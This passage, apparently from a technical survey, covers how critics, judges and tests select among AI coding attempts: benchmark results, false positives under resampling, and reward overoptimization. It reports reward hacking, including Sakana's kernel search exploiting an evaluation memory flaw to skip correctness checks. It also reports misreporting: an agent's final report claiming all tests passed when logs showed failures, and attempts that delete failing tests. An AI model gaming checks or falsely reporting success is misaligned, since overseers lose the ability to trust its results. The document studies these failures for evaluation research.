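| G | wrong | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| H | wrong | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| I | wrong | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| J | correct | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The usual measures give the two critics identical results:

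- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Each critic wrongly accepts E and wrongly rejects J, so its accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, which is 4 out of 5.
- Recall is the share of correct attempts that the critic accepts, also 4 out of 5.
- Pairwise accuracy uses the 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. Each critic prefers the correct attempt in 20 of them, or 80%.
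- AUC is the same calculation for attempts scored separately, with a tie counting as half. Both critics have an AUC of 0.80.
- Calibration error is the gap between stated and actual success rates. The five accepted attempts have an average score of 0.85 and succeed 80% of the time. The five rejected ones average 0.15 and succeed 20% of the time. The error is 0.05 in both groups.

Best-of-10 nevertheless returns a correct attempt with X and a wrong one with Y.

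Calibration matters for early stopping but not for best-of-n. If X halved all its scores, it would reject every attempt and its accuracy would fall to 50%, but best-of-10 would still return A.

### Why the highest scores decide

Suppose a system draws n of the ten attempts at random and returns the one with the highest score. The attempt that the critic ranks i-th wins if the system draws it and none of those above it. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the probability is:

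P(attempt ranked i wins) = C(10 − i, n − 1) ÷ C(10, n)

With n = 5, the top-ranked attempt wins half the time, and one of the top three wins about 92% of the time. The critic's ordering of the bottom half hardly affects the result.

| Attempts drawn (n) | Selected score with X | Selected score with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

Critics with the same AUC do equally well at choosing between two attempts. With more attempts, the result depends increasingly on the top of the critic's ranking, which AUC barely reflects.

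AUC can also mislead when researchers pool attempts at different tasks. Suppose a critic gives 0.9 to all ten attempts at an easy task, of which eight succeed, and 0.1 to all ten at a hard task, of which two succeed. Its pooled AUC is 0.80 because it scores the easy task higher. But it gives every attempt at the same task the same score, so it is useless for choosing among them. To evaluate a critic for selection, researchers need to compute AUC within each task and then average the results.

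### Choosing the correct program: CodeJudgeBench

*CodeJudgeBench*, presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026, measures pairwise accuracy. Each of its 5,352 items pairs a correct answer to a competition programming problem with an incorrect one, and the judge has to choose between them without running any code. In the code generation task, the answers are programs. In code repair, they are fixes for a faulty program, and the judge also sees the error message. In test generation, they are tests, each an input with its expected output.

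The table shows five of the 26 judges:

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better than the others, even when much smaller. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model fine-tuned to compare answers, did worse than the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurate the best judges are now.

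Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 99% of the easy code generation pairs and 62% of the hard ones. But the benchmark defines difficulty by how many leading judges got a pair right, so scores on hard pairs are low partly by definition.

Scoring each program separately from 1 to 5 produced ties on about half of the code generation pairs. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7%. With ties broken at random, QwQ-32B would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. Ties therefore explain most, but not all, of the apparent difference between the two methods.

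The direction of a judge's position bias can depend on the task. Qwen3-32B did better when the correct answer came first in code generation, but when it came second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that prompt design also changes a code judge's decisions.

Splitting the judgment into smaller questions doesn't necessarily help. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tests a system in which one model forms an opinion about a program, a second turns it into separate claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the first model's reasoning. The program with more confirmed claims wins. On CodeJudgeBench pairs, this system chose correctly 20.7% of the time, mostly because it declared so many ties. When asked directly, the same model chose correctly 73.4% of the time.

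In 76.6% of comparisons, the system used the same questions for both programs. Aly and colleagues blame this for the ties, but Agentic Rubrics uses the same questions for every patch and still tells patches apart, because its questions concern what the task requires and different patches can get different answers. In the system Aly and colleagues studied, the checker accepted 80.7% of all claims, so its answers rarely differed between programs.

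### Judges as selectors: JETTS

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges improve a policy's output. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers mathematics, programming and instruction following. They tested ten judges on answers from eight policies. The judges had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and most were fine-tuned to judge text in general.

For reranking, each policy generated ten answers to each question, one by greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next token) and nine by sampling. The helpfulness score is the recovered share with the greedy answer as the baseline. Greedy answers are often better than sampled ones, and choosing randomly among the ten gave an average helpfulness of −0.19. A judge that scores slightly below zero is therefore better than random choice, but a developer would get better results by using the greedy answer without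 a judge.

On JETTS, the best judge, Skywork-Critic-70B, had a helpfulness of 0.18 averaged over all three domains. On programming, most judges scored below zero, and larger judges did no better than smaller ones. This fits CodeJudgeBench, where Skywork-Critic-70B did only slightly better than guessing on code. GPT-5.4 nano's gains on SWE-bench Verified show that newer judges can improve code selection, so the weak JETTS result has more to do with the judges of 2024 than with judging as a method.

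JETTS also tested beam search, in which the judge evaluates unfinished answers. After each line, the judge keeps five of ten candidates, and the policy writes two continuations of each. On programming, only the larger judges helped, and only Skywork-Critic-70B's gain was statistically significant. A 7-billion-parameter critic trained to score steps in mathematical solutions had the highest average across mathematics and programming, although it had no training on code.

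In the third test, the judge critiqued the policy's answer, the policy could revise it up to nine times, and the judge then picked one version. No judge's critiques led to better results than both the greedy answer and reranking ten separate answers. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found that the critiques often focused on style. Some praised wrong answers for being easy to follow. Others objected to minor details in correct answers, which sometimes led the policy to make those answers wrong.

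### Web agents and written critiques

Tests for web agents are often hand-written rules, for example that a page must contain certain text when the run ends. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks by agents based on four models. The experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it had side effects and whether the agent repeated itself. The benchmarks' rules tended to underreport success, so a judge that accepts a run the rules reject may be right.

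A correct verdict can still come with a wrong explanation, which matters if the policy is going to act on it. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, asked people to rate judges' explanations. The agents worked on customer support and data science programming. At every step, a judge saw the run up to that point and decided whether the step contained an error. Three experienced data scientists then read the full runs and put each flagged error into one of three categories:

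| Judge | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | No error there | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 58% | 26% | 16% | 430 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 35% | 24% | 41% | 453 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60% | 27% | 13% | 248 |

These shares come from the paper's counts. Its abstract gives slightly higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% for identifying the right step and 65% for identifying the reason.

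In about a quarter of the flags, the critic found a real error but explained it badly. In a revision loop, such a critique could direct the policy to the error but mislead it about how to fix it.

The annotators reviewed only the errors that judges had flagged, so the percentages measure precision, not recall. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS with high effort were about equally precise, but GPT-OSS correctly found and explained 250 errors, compared with 148 for Qwen3. The number of errors that both missed is unknown.

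### SWE-Critix and the rule that always answers "resolved"

SWE-Critix, the critic that explains its verdicts, was more accurate overall than a rule that always answers "resolved" (78% compared with 66%). Hu and Chong also give results for the three collections that the tasks came from:

| Task collection | Attempts | Always "resolved" | SWE-Critix | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
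| R2E-Gym | 5,846 | 68% | 62% | 67% | 52% |
| SWE-rebench | 11,872 | 65% | 78% | 79% | 77% |
| SWE-smith | 25,727 | 66% | 82% | 92% | 61% |

On R2E-Gym, the critic is less accurate than a rule that gives every attempt the same verdict. That rule can't help with selection, though. Of the attempts the critic accepted, 75% had passed, compared with 68% of all attempts, so choosing an accepted attempt would probably be slightly better than choosing at random.

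By AUC, the critic does best on SWE-rebench (0.78), followed by SWE-smith (0.76) and R2E-Gym (0.60). Because the critic outputs only yes or no, its AUC is the average of the last two columns. Accuracy is highest on SWE-smith because the critic outputs yes more often there and most attempts in that collection succeed. These AUCs pool attempts at different tasks, so part of them may come from recognising easy tasks.

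Hu and Chong suggest that the critic does badly on R2E-Gym because less of its training data came from that collection. This is plausible, since R2E-Gym supplied only 13% of the test attempts and probably a similar share of the training data. But less reliable tests in R2E-Gym would have the same effect. Training on equal amounts of data from each collection would help separate the two explanations.

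The test conditions were also fairly favourable. Hu and Chong held out 20% of the issues but no whole projects, so the critic may have been trained on other issues from the same projects. All attempts came from one model in one agent, and Hu and Chong had removed those that were longer than 64,000 tokens or had no patch. The critic could be less accurate on attempts from a new policy or on an unfamiliar project.

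### Testing for bias with damaged runs

To measure a judge's bias, researchers need pairs of attempts in which they know which is better. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) creates these pairs by damaging a copy of a good answer or agent run. The judge sees both versions in both orders and should choose the original each time. This method requires no human labels or tests.

BabelJudge damages agent runs in nine ways. It inserts an invented tool call between real steps, changes a tool's input, removes an input, adds a meaningless input, swaps one tool for another, alters a tool's output, drops a step, stops the run halfway, or repeats steps at the end. Repeating steps makes the run longer, so a judge that prefers the damaged version probably favours length.

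KC reports results only for text, not for agent runs. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, preferred answers padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 judgments (7.5%) in English and 10 of 40 (25%) in Hindi. These judgments used ten original answers per language. In English overall, the model chose the original answer 81.5% of the time, but it gave the same verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped for only 63% of pairs.

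The method assumes that the damage makes the run worse. This assumption is safe for a corrupted tool input but less so for a dropped step, which could have been unnecessary. Artificial damage may also be easier to notice than agents' real mistakes.

None of BabelJudge's nine changes adds a false claim of success, although such claims may have misled R2E-Gym's critic. Judges can notice these claims. In *AgentLens*, a judge marked down runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro's final report said all tests had passed when the log showed failures. BabelJudge's method could easily be used to measure how often judges miss such claims, by changing only the final message of a failed run.

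*AgentLens* also gives some evidence that judges favour their own model family most when rating how pleasant an agent is to work with. On that question, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each preferred their own family's agent in 11 comparisons and never both preferred the other's. On the quality of the end result, each preferred their own family's agent in 7 comparisons, and both preferred the other's in 3. The bias may be weaker on questions with more objective answers.

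### Repository-grounded rubrics

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) adapts the checklists of Agentic Rubrics to measure how much of a task a patch completes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the criteria and is told to include only those that any correct solution could meet. GPT-5.4 then applies them.

In one study, researchers used a critic to score 7,291 patches that 15 systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. On the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, the average AUC within a task was 0.826. The critic scored every passing patch above every failing one on 27% of these tasks, and its ranking was no better than chance on 9%.

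This AUC may overstate how well the rubric can choose among one policy's attempts, because the patches for each task came from different systems. Failing patches from stronger systems scored higher than those from weaker ones, so the rubric may partly reward signs of a strong system. The average score gap between a system's passing and failing patches was 0.48 for the weakest system but only 0.06 for the strongest. The score may therefore do little to distinguish passing from failing attempts by a strong policy.

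Scores also depend on the rubric. The judge gave a patch nearly identical scores when it reused the same rubric, but the score changed by 0.11 on average when Claude wrote a new rubric for the task. Best-of-n avoids part of this problem if all attempts at a task share a rubric, but it could still select a different patch under a different rubric.

Critics sometimes make basic scoring errors. One patch for Astropy, an astronomy library, scored 0.943 even though a badly indented line stopped the code from loading. For a Django issue about default file permissions, four patches made only the same one-line change, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

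### What faulty tests do to these figures

Nearly all the code labels above come from tests, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct patches. If a critic is right with probability a, the label is wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of error are independent, then:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Random label errors make a good critic look worse than it is. If 10% of labels are wrong (e = 10%), a perfect critic scores 90%, and a critic that is right 85% of the time scores 78%.

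A critic's errors may not be independent of errors in the tests used to evaluate it. A critic trained on test results can learn to reject the same correct solutions that the tests reject. Those rejections are then scored as correct, so the critic's measured accuracy can be higher than its true accuracy. This could affect SWE-Critix, whose training reward and evaluation both come from tests.

Gerek and colleagues describe cases where rubric scores and tests disagreed, in both directions. In one Django issue, a date form crashed when a user entered a year that was too large. Nine patches handled the error the way the existing code handled other invalid dates, and each got a perfect rubric score. All nine failed because the test required the exact text "0-0-0", which doesn't appear in the issue. In another issue, a patch passed all the tests but broke a related sorting feature that the tests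 didn't cover. The rubric included that feature and gave the patch 0.083, although some of its other criteria were unfair.

One of these faults affects within-task measures less. None of the 15 systems passed the date-form test, so the average AUC excludes that task because it has no passing patches. Pooled comparisons include it, and there the nine patches look like the rubric's mistakes. Of all failing patches, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing one, and an unknown number of these may be correct. A test that accepts only some of the correct patches still distorts both within-task and pooled measures.

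### Which scores predict selection gains

RewardBench, a popular benchmark for critics, is a poor guide to how much a judge improves selection. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Critic differ by about four points on it, but their helpfulness in reranking on JETTS is 0.04 and 0.18, respectively. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one by its style. In best-of-n, the answers usually come from the same model, so style is less informative.

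*CodeJudgeBench* takes both answers in a pair from the same model, and its pairwise accuracy is a better guide. It also tests judges on five programs per problem, counting a judge as successful only if it prefers a correct program to every incorrect one. The judges' ranking stayed mostly the same, but AceReason-Nemotron-14B was an exception. It was about as accurate as Qwen3-14B on single pairs (72.9% and 72.4%), but with five programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro it succeeded 29.9% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Qwen3-14B. *CodeJudgeBench* attributes this to AceReason's stronger position bias, which has more chances to cause an error when a program has to win several comparisons.

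AUC has a mixed record as a predictor of how much a critic improves selection. Adding rubrics to the OpenHands critic trained on merged pull requests lowered its AUC on real-world outcomes but greatly improved its selection on SWE-bench. The two measures used different tasks, which may explain the conflict. Shum and colleagues, however, found critics that improved selection equally despite different AUCs.

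The safest way to predict a selection gain is to measure the selected score on stored attempts from the policy the critic will be used with. If the critic scores each attempt separately, the ranking formula above can estimate the selected score for every n up to the pool size from one set of scores and labels.

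## Resampling until the tests pass: false positives on HumanEval

The simplest way to use tests as a critic is resampling, which means generating programs until one passes and returning it. If tests never accepted a wrong program, resampling would eventually solve every task the model has any chance of solving, so a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying more often. The rising oracle scores in *Large Language Monkeys* encouraged this hope, although Brown and colleagues warned that software tests are less thorough than proof checkers and can accept wrong programs.

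In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first posted November 2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured how much these false positives matter.

### Two sets of tests for the same problems

Each HumanEval problem asks for a short Python function and comes with a few tests. HumanEval+ keeps the problems but has about 80 times as many tests. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model. They filtered the programs with the original tests, then used HumanEval+ to find which passing programs were wrong. They did the same on MBPP with at least 50 programs per problem. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna 7B, to GPT-4o.

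One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen, an older open model, wrote a program that also converts each number to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The original tests contain only integers, so the program passes. Another asks for a list of number words to be sorted, and Code Llama 7B's program passes even though it drops repeated words.

Some of the failures are more debatable. One program raises an error on an empty list, where HumanEval+ requires it to return an empty list, and the problem description doesn't make clear which is right. Another gives the right output but takes too long on large inputs. The count of false positives may include a few acceptable programs, but it also omits any wrong programs that pass HumanEval+.

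### The ceiling

Suppose that on one task, 30% of a model's programs are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and the remaining 60% fail. Resampling discards the failures, so the program it returns comes from the 40% that pass. The probability that this program is correct is:

correct ÷ (correct + wrong but passing) = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%

More attempts only raise the chance that some program passes. After k attempts, the model has returned a correct program with probability 0.75 × (1 − 0.6^k), which is 30% for one attempt, 69% for five and 74.5% for ten, and never exceeds 75%. A model that is right 80% of the time in one attempt is therefore more accurate, however many attempts the weaker model makes.

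Correct programs that fail the tests are a smaller problem for resampling, because the model can keep trying until another correct program passes, unless the tests reject every correct program. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether that happens in practice. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that it can, since some tests require a function name that doesn't appear in the issue. On such a task, more attempts may add only false positives or patches that happen to use that name.

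### Weaker models and thin tests

On both HumanEval and MBPP, programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. The relationship was close to linear and held across several model families. In many cases, the highest score a weaker model could reach by resampling was below GPT-4o's score with a single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write fragile programs that pass only because the tests are limited. But much of the same pattern would appear even if every model's wrong programs were equally likely to pass. Suppose the tests accept a quarter of them. If a model is right 80% of the time, 5% of its programs are false positives, and 94% of its passing programs are correct. If a model is right 30% of the time, 17.5% of its programs are false positives, and only 63% of its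 passing programs are correct. The weaker model has more false positives here because it writes more wrong programs, and the ceiling applies under either explanation.

Much of the effect comes from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in the analysis, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. The relationship between a model's strength and its false positives was stronger on these problems than on the full set.

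### When a wrong answer has a cost

The share of tasks with a correct answer still rises with every attempt, so the ceiling alone isn't a reason to stop early. But a wrong program that passes the tests can be worse than no program, because a developer may use it. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave 1 point for returning a correct program, 0 for returning nothing, and a penalty for returning a wrong one. They tried penalties from 0 to 8 points and up to 200 attempts per problem, averaging across 1,000 random orderings of the attempts.

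With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though extra attempts were free. With high enough penalties, the best choice was to make no attempt.

A program that passes the tests after many failed attempts is more likely to be wrong than one that passes early, because the tasks that take many attempts are mostly hard. Each new attempt at a given task has the same chance of passing as the last, but easy tasks are usually finished after one or two attempts. On the hard tasks that remain, correct programs are rare and a larger share of the passing programs are wrong.

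A simple model with easy and hard tasks illustrates this, using values that Stroebl and colleagues estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and 87% of the programs written for them are correct, compared with 13% for hard tasks. All correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones pass the tests.

- **Easy task:** 87% of programs are correct and 3.25% are wrong but pass, so 96% of passing programs are correct.
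- **Hard task:** 13% of programs are correct and 21.75% are wrong but pass, so only 37% of passing programs are correct.

The system doesn't know which kind of task it has. The table shows what happens on each attempt if all the earlier ones failed:

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
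| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% | 42% |
| 4 | over 99% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 38% |

If the penalty for a wrong program is 1 point, another attempt is worthwhile only if more than half of the programs that pass on that attempt are correct, so the system should stop after two attempts. A penalty of 4 points raises the required share to 80%, which only the first attempt meets. If the penalty is above about 5 points, even the first attempt isn't worthwhile.

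With unlimited attempts, the system would return a correct program for 72% of tasks, up from 56% after one attempt, but it would also return a wrong program for 28% of tasks, up from 11%. If the penalty for a wrong program is below about 0.6 points, every extra attempt has a positive expected value in this model, even on hard tasks. Limiting the number of attempts therefore helps only when the penalty is larger.

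The share of false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best limit on attempts was much higher for the latter when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why the models differed.

A system can use the number of failed attempts as a warning. In the example, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, but one that passes on the fourth is correct only 38% of the time. A developer should therefore review a program that passed on the fourth attempt more carefully, even though both passed the same tests.

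### Code quality

False positives also tended to be less readable. In a separate experiment, Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow one of four style rules, such as formatting names a particular way, keeping lines and functions short, or adding a comment to every line. For every model and rule, the programs that passed only the original tests followed the rule less often than those that also passed HumanEval+.

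Some of this difference may come from the difficulty of the problems. False positives are more common on hard problems, whose solutions may be longer and have more names to get wrong. Comparing correct and incorrect programs for the same problem would better test whether careless logic and careless style go together. Whatever the cause, the programs most likely to contain hidden bugs are also harder for developers to read.

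### Raising the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the tests as well as the model. In the first example, tests that cut the share of wrong but passing programs from 10% to 2% would raise the ceiling from 75% to about 94%. HumanEval's original tests were unusually thin, so the size of the effect there is a poor guide to projects with thorough tests. Better tests help most when they target the mistakes a model makes. For example, a hundred more lists of integers wouldn't catch the program that converts 2.5 to 2.

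The system could also collect many passing programs instead of returning the first, run them on new inputs, and return one from the largest group whose outputs agree, much as CodeT does. In the example with a 75% ceiling, this will almost always choose a correct program. It is less reliable on the hard tasks in the table, where only 37% of passing programs are correct.

HumanEval and MBPP come with human-written tests, which a developer with a new task may not have. Stroebl and colleagues leave open what happens when a model writes the tests. They expect such tests to reject some correct programs, as R2E-Gym's did, and suggest that the gap between weak and strong models could widen if each model relies on its own tests.

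### False positives on repository tasks

False positives are also common among current coding agents working on whole projects. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, all written by the benchmark's 30 highest-ranked agents. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

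GPT-5 wrote the stronger tests using the issue, the human-written fix and the existing tests. It first wrote tests for edge cases and for untested code related to the fix. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject any that the first round of tests missed. Most of the improvement came from the first round, which exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. The full process did so on 251.

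In one Django task, the agent had to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The password must be text, so the human-written fix converts it to text first. The original test used only a text password, and 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task, in which a patch can correct `escape()` but omit a necessary change to `urlize()`, which relies on it. The tests check only `escape()`, so the incomplete fix passes.

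Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They classified 47% as having faulty logic and 35% as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

Tests based on a known fix can also reject correct patches that work differently. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand, found this problem on 53 tasks, and corrected the tests. Excluding those tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. An earlier attempt to strengthen the benchmark, UTBoost, rejected only about 1% of the same patches, so the estimate depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers test the patches.

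These false positives affect SWE-bench results throughout this field, including the oracle scores. With more attempts, wrong patches have more chances to pass and count as solutions. Tests that reject correct patches lower the scores, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. But the sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

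Yu and colleagues didn't resample any agent, so their results don't show whether patches become less trustworthy with more attempts. The five highest-ranked agents had original scores within 2.4 points of one another, too close to test whether weaker agents produce more false positives. The method also needs a known fix, so a developer can't use it to filter patches for a new bug.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

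A search can also exploit mistakes in the code that runs the tests. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer*). A language model first translates an operation written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into a kernel. Several models then propose faster versions. The evaluation code compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures the kernel's speed. The prompt for later proposals includes up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest.

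The company tested the system on the 250 operations in KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford. It reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of them, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. For some operations, it reported speedups of 50 times or more.

Within days, a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the evaluation code was not checking them properly (Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, 2025). Sakana AI then issued a correction acknowledging that the search had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

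Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how one such exploit works. The evaluation code runs the PyTorch version first, which leaves the correct result in the processor's memory. It then runs the new kernel and reads the kernel's output from the same location. A kernel that does nothing leaves the correct result unchanged, so it passes and appears extremely fast.

When a search returns the fastest kernel that passes, even a rare exploit is likely to be selected if it appears. Suppose one kernel in 500 skips the work and still passes. A search over 40 kernels has about an 8% chance of producing at least one such kernel, which would probably be the fastest and so be returned. Over 250 operations, this would happen about 19 times. The actual rate could be higher, because later prompts would include the exploit as the best example so far.

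Other large speedups came from flaws in the benchmark's tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from Sakana AI, examines these flaws. One kernel appeared to be 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its task applies softmax to a single number. Softmax rescales a set of numbers so that they add up to 1, so the result is always 1, and the kernel uses that constant instead of the calculated value. Because its output is correct for every input, more output tests wouldn't catch the shortcut.

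Another kernel, for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, was 51 times faster because the PyTorch version did the calculation inefficiently. The original report had given diagonal matrix multiplication as an example of a speedup of more than 50 times.

The follow-up used a revised system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. Its average speedup was 3.13 times on all 200, but 1.49 times after the researchers excluded the flawed tasks. The drop reflects more than cheating, because a correct kernel can beat an inefficient PyTorch version without any trick. The researchers also built a stricter benchmark that runs each kernel with several input sizes, starting weights and random seeds.

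Stanford's lab also changed KernelBench. It repaired tasks whose output was nearly constant, lengthened very short tasks to make their timings more meaningful, and added more varied test inputs. It also recommends comparing each kernel with the physical limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision in question. The multiplication must therefore take at least 0.138 milliseconds, so a faster time means the kernel skipped some of the work or the measurement is wrong.

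This check catches only impossible speeds, and the lab still recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels directly. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) inspects kernels from Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 tasks, it looks for exploits in the fastest kernel recorded as correct. If that kernel contains an exploit or only calls existing PyTorch functions, the paper checks the next fastest, until it accepts a kernel or has rejected them all.

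## When more samples make the chosen output worse

Resampling stops at the first program that passes the tests, but best-of-n selects the attempt the critic scores highest, so a single overrated wrong attempt can displace any number of correct ones. The policy is more likely to produce such an attempt as the number of attempts, n, grows. Overoptimization occurs when the critic's score for the chosen attempt keeps rising with n while the attempt's true quality stalls or falls.

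### One overrated attempt in a hundred

Suppose that 50% of a policy's attempts at a task are correct, 49% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but get the critic's highest scores, perhaps because their logs falsely show every test passing. The critic still ranks every correct attempt above every plainly wrong one.

Best-of-n succeeds if none of the n attempts is overrated and at least one is correct. The probability that none is overrated is 0.99^n, which includes the 0.49^n chance that all of them are plainly wrong. The probability of success is therefore:

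P(correct) = 0.99^n − 0.49^n

Suppose instead that the system accepts the first attempt that scores above a threshold, and that the correct and overrated attempts pass while the plainly wrong ones fail. Of the attempts that pass, 50 in 51 are correct, so the probability of success is (50 ÷ 51) × (1 − 0.49^n).

| Attempts (n) | Highest score | First attempt that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
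| 6 | 93% | 97% |
| 16 | 85% | 98% |
| 64 | 53% | 98% |
| 256 | 8% | 98% |

Adding a sixth attempt to best-of-n turns failure into success 1.4% of the time. This happens when the sixth attempt is correct and the first five were all plainly wrong. The sixth attempt also replaces a correct choice with a wrong one 0.9% of the time. For a seventh attempt, these figures are 0.7% and 0.9%, so the success rate peaks at six attempts. With 69 or more attempts, best-of-n succeeds less often than a single attempt.

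Accepting the first attempt that passes the threshold avoids this decline because later attempts can't replace it. The share of wrong answers still rises, but only to about 2%. The drawback is that the system ignores score differences above the threshold, which would be useful if the critic's highest scores were its most reliable.

The AUC does not reveal the decline. It is 0.98 in this example because the critic misranks only one in 50 wrong attempts.

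### What the divergence bound limits

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how much it changes the distribution of outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected output, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made that output, then averages over the selected outputs. For best-of-n:

KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

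With natural logarithms, the bound is 0.96 for six attempts, 3.2 for 64 and about 10 for 60,000.

Many papers had used this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the critic prefers one. Selection can raise that output's probability from 50% to at most 100%, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that samples almost never repeat, as with an agent's long logs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound and similar ones for other measures of divergence.

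The bound limits how far selection moves the outputs from what the policy normally produces, but it doesn't guarantee that they improve. It holds for every n in the example above, including the range where success falls from 93% to 53%.

The formula that Beirami and colleagues derive for each output's chance of selection also implies a more practical limit. Best-of-n can make any output, or group of outputs, at most n times as likely as in a single attempt. If one attempt in 10,000 deletes a failing test, best-of-16 returns such an attempt at most 16 times in 10,000, however highly the critic scores it. With 64 attempts and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 64%, which is too high to rule out the decline in the example.

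### The first measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure carefully how quality changes as selection increases. Human ratings for that many outputs would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller critics, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. The critics then chose among a policy's answers, and the gold model scored the chosen ones.

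As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the critics' own scores continued to rise. A simple formula fits the gold score:

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

R is the improvement over a single answer. α describes the initial benefit of selection, and β describes how quickly the critic's errors erode it. R peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows slowly with n, if quality peaks at 16 answers, it falls back to the single-answer level only at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

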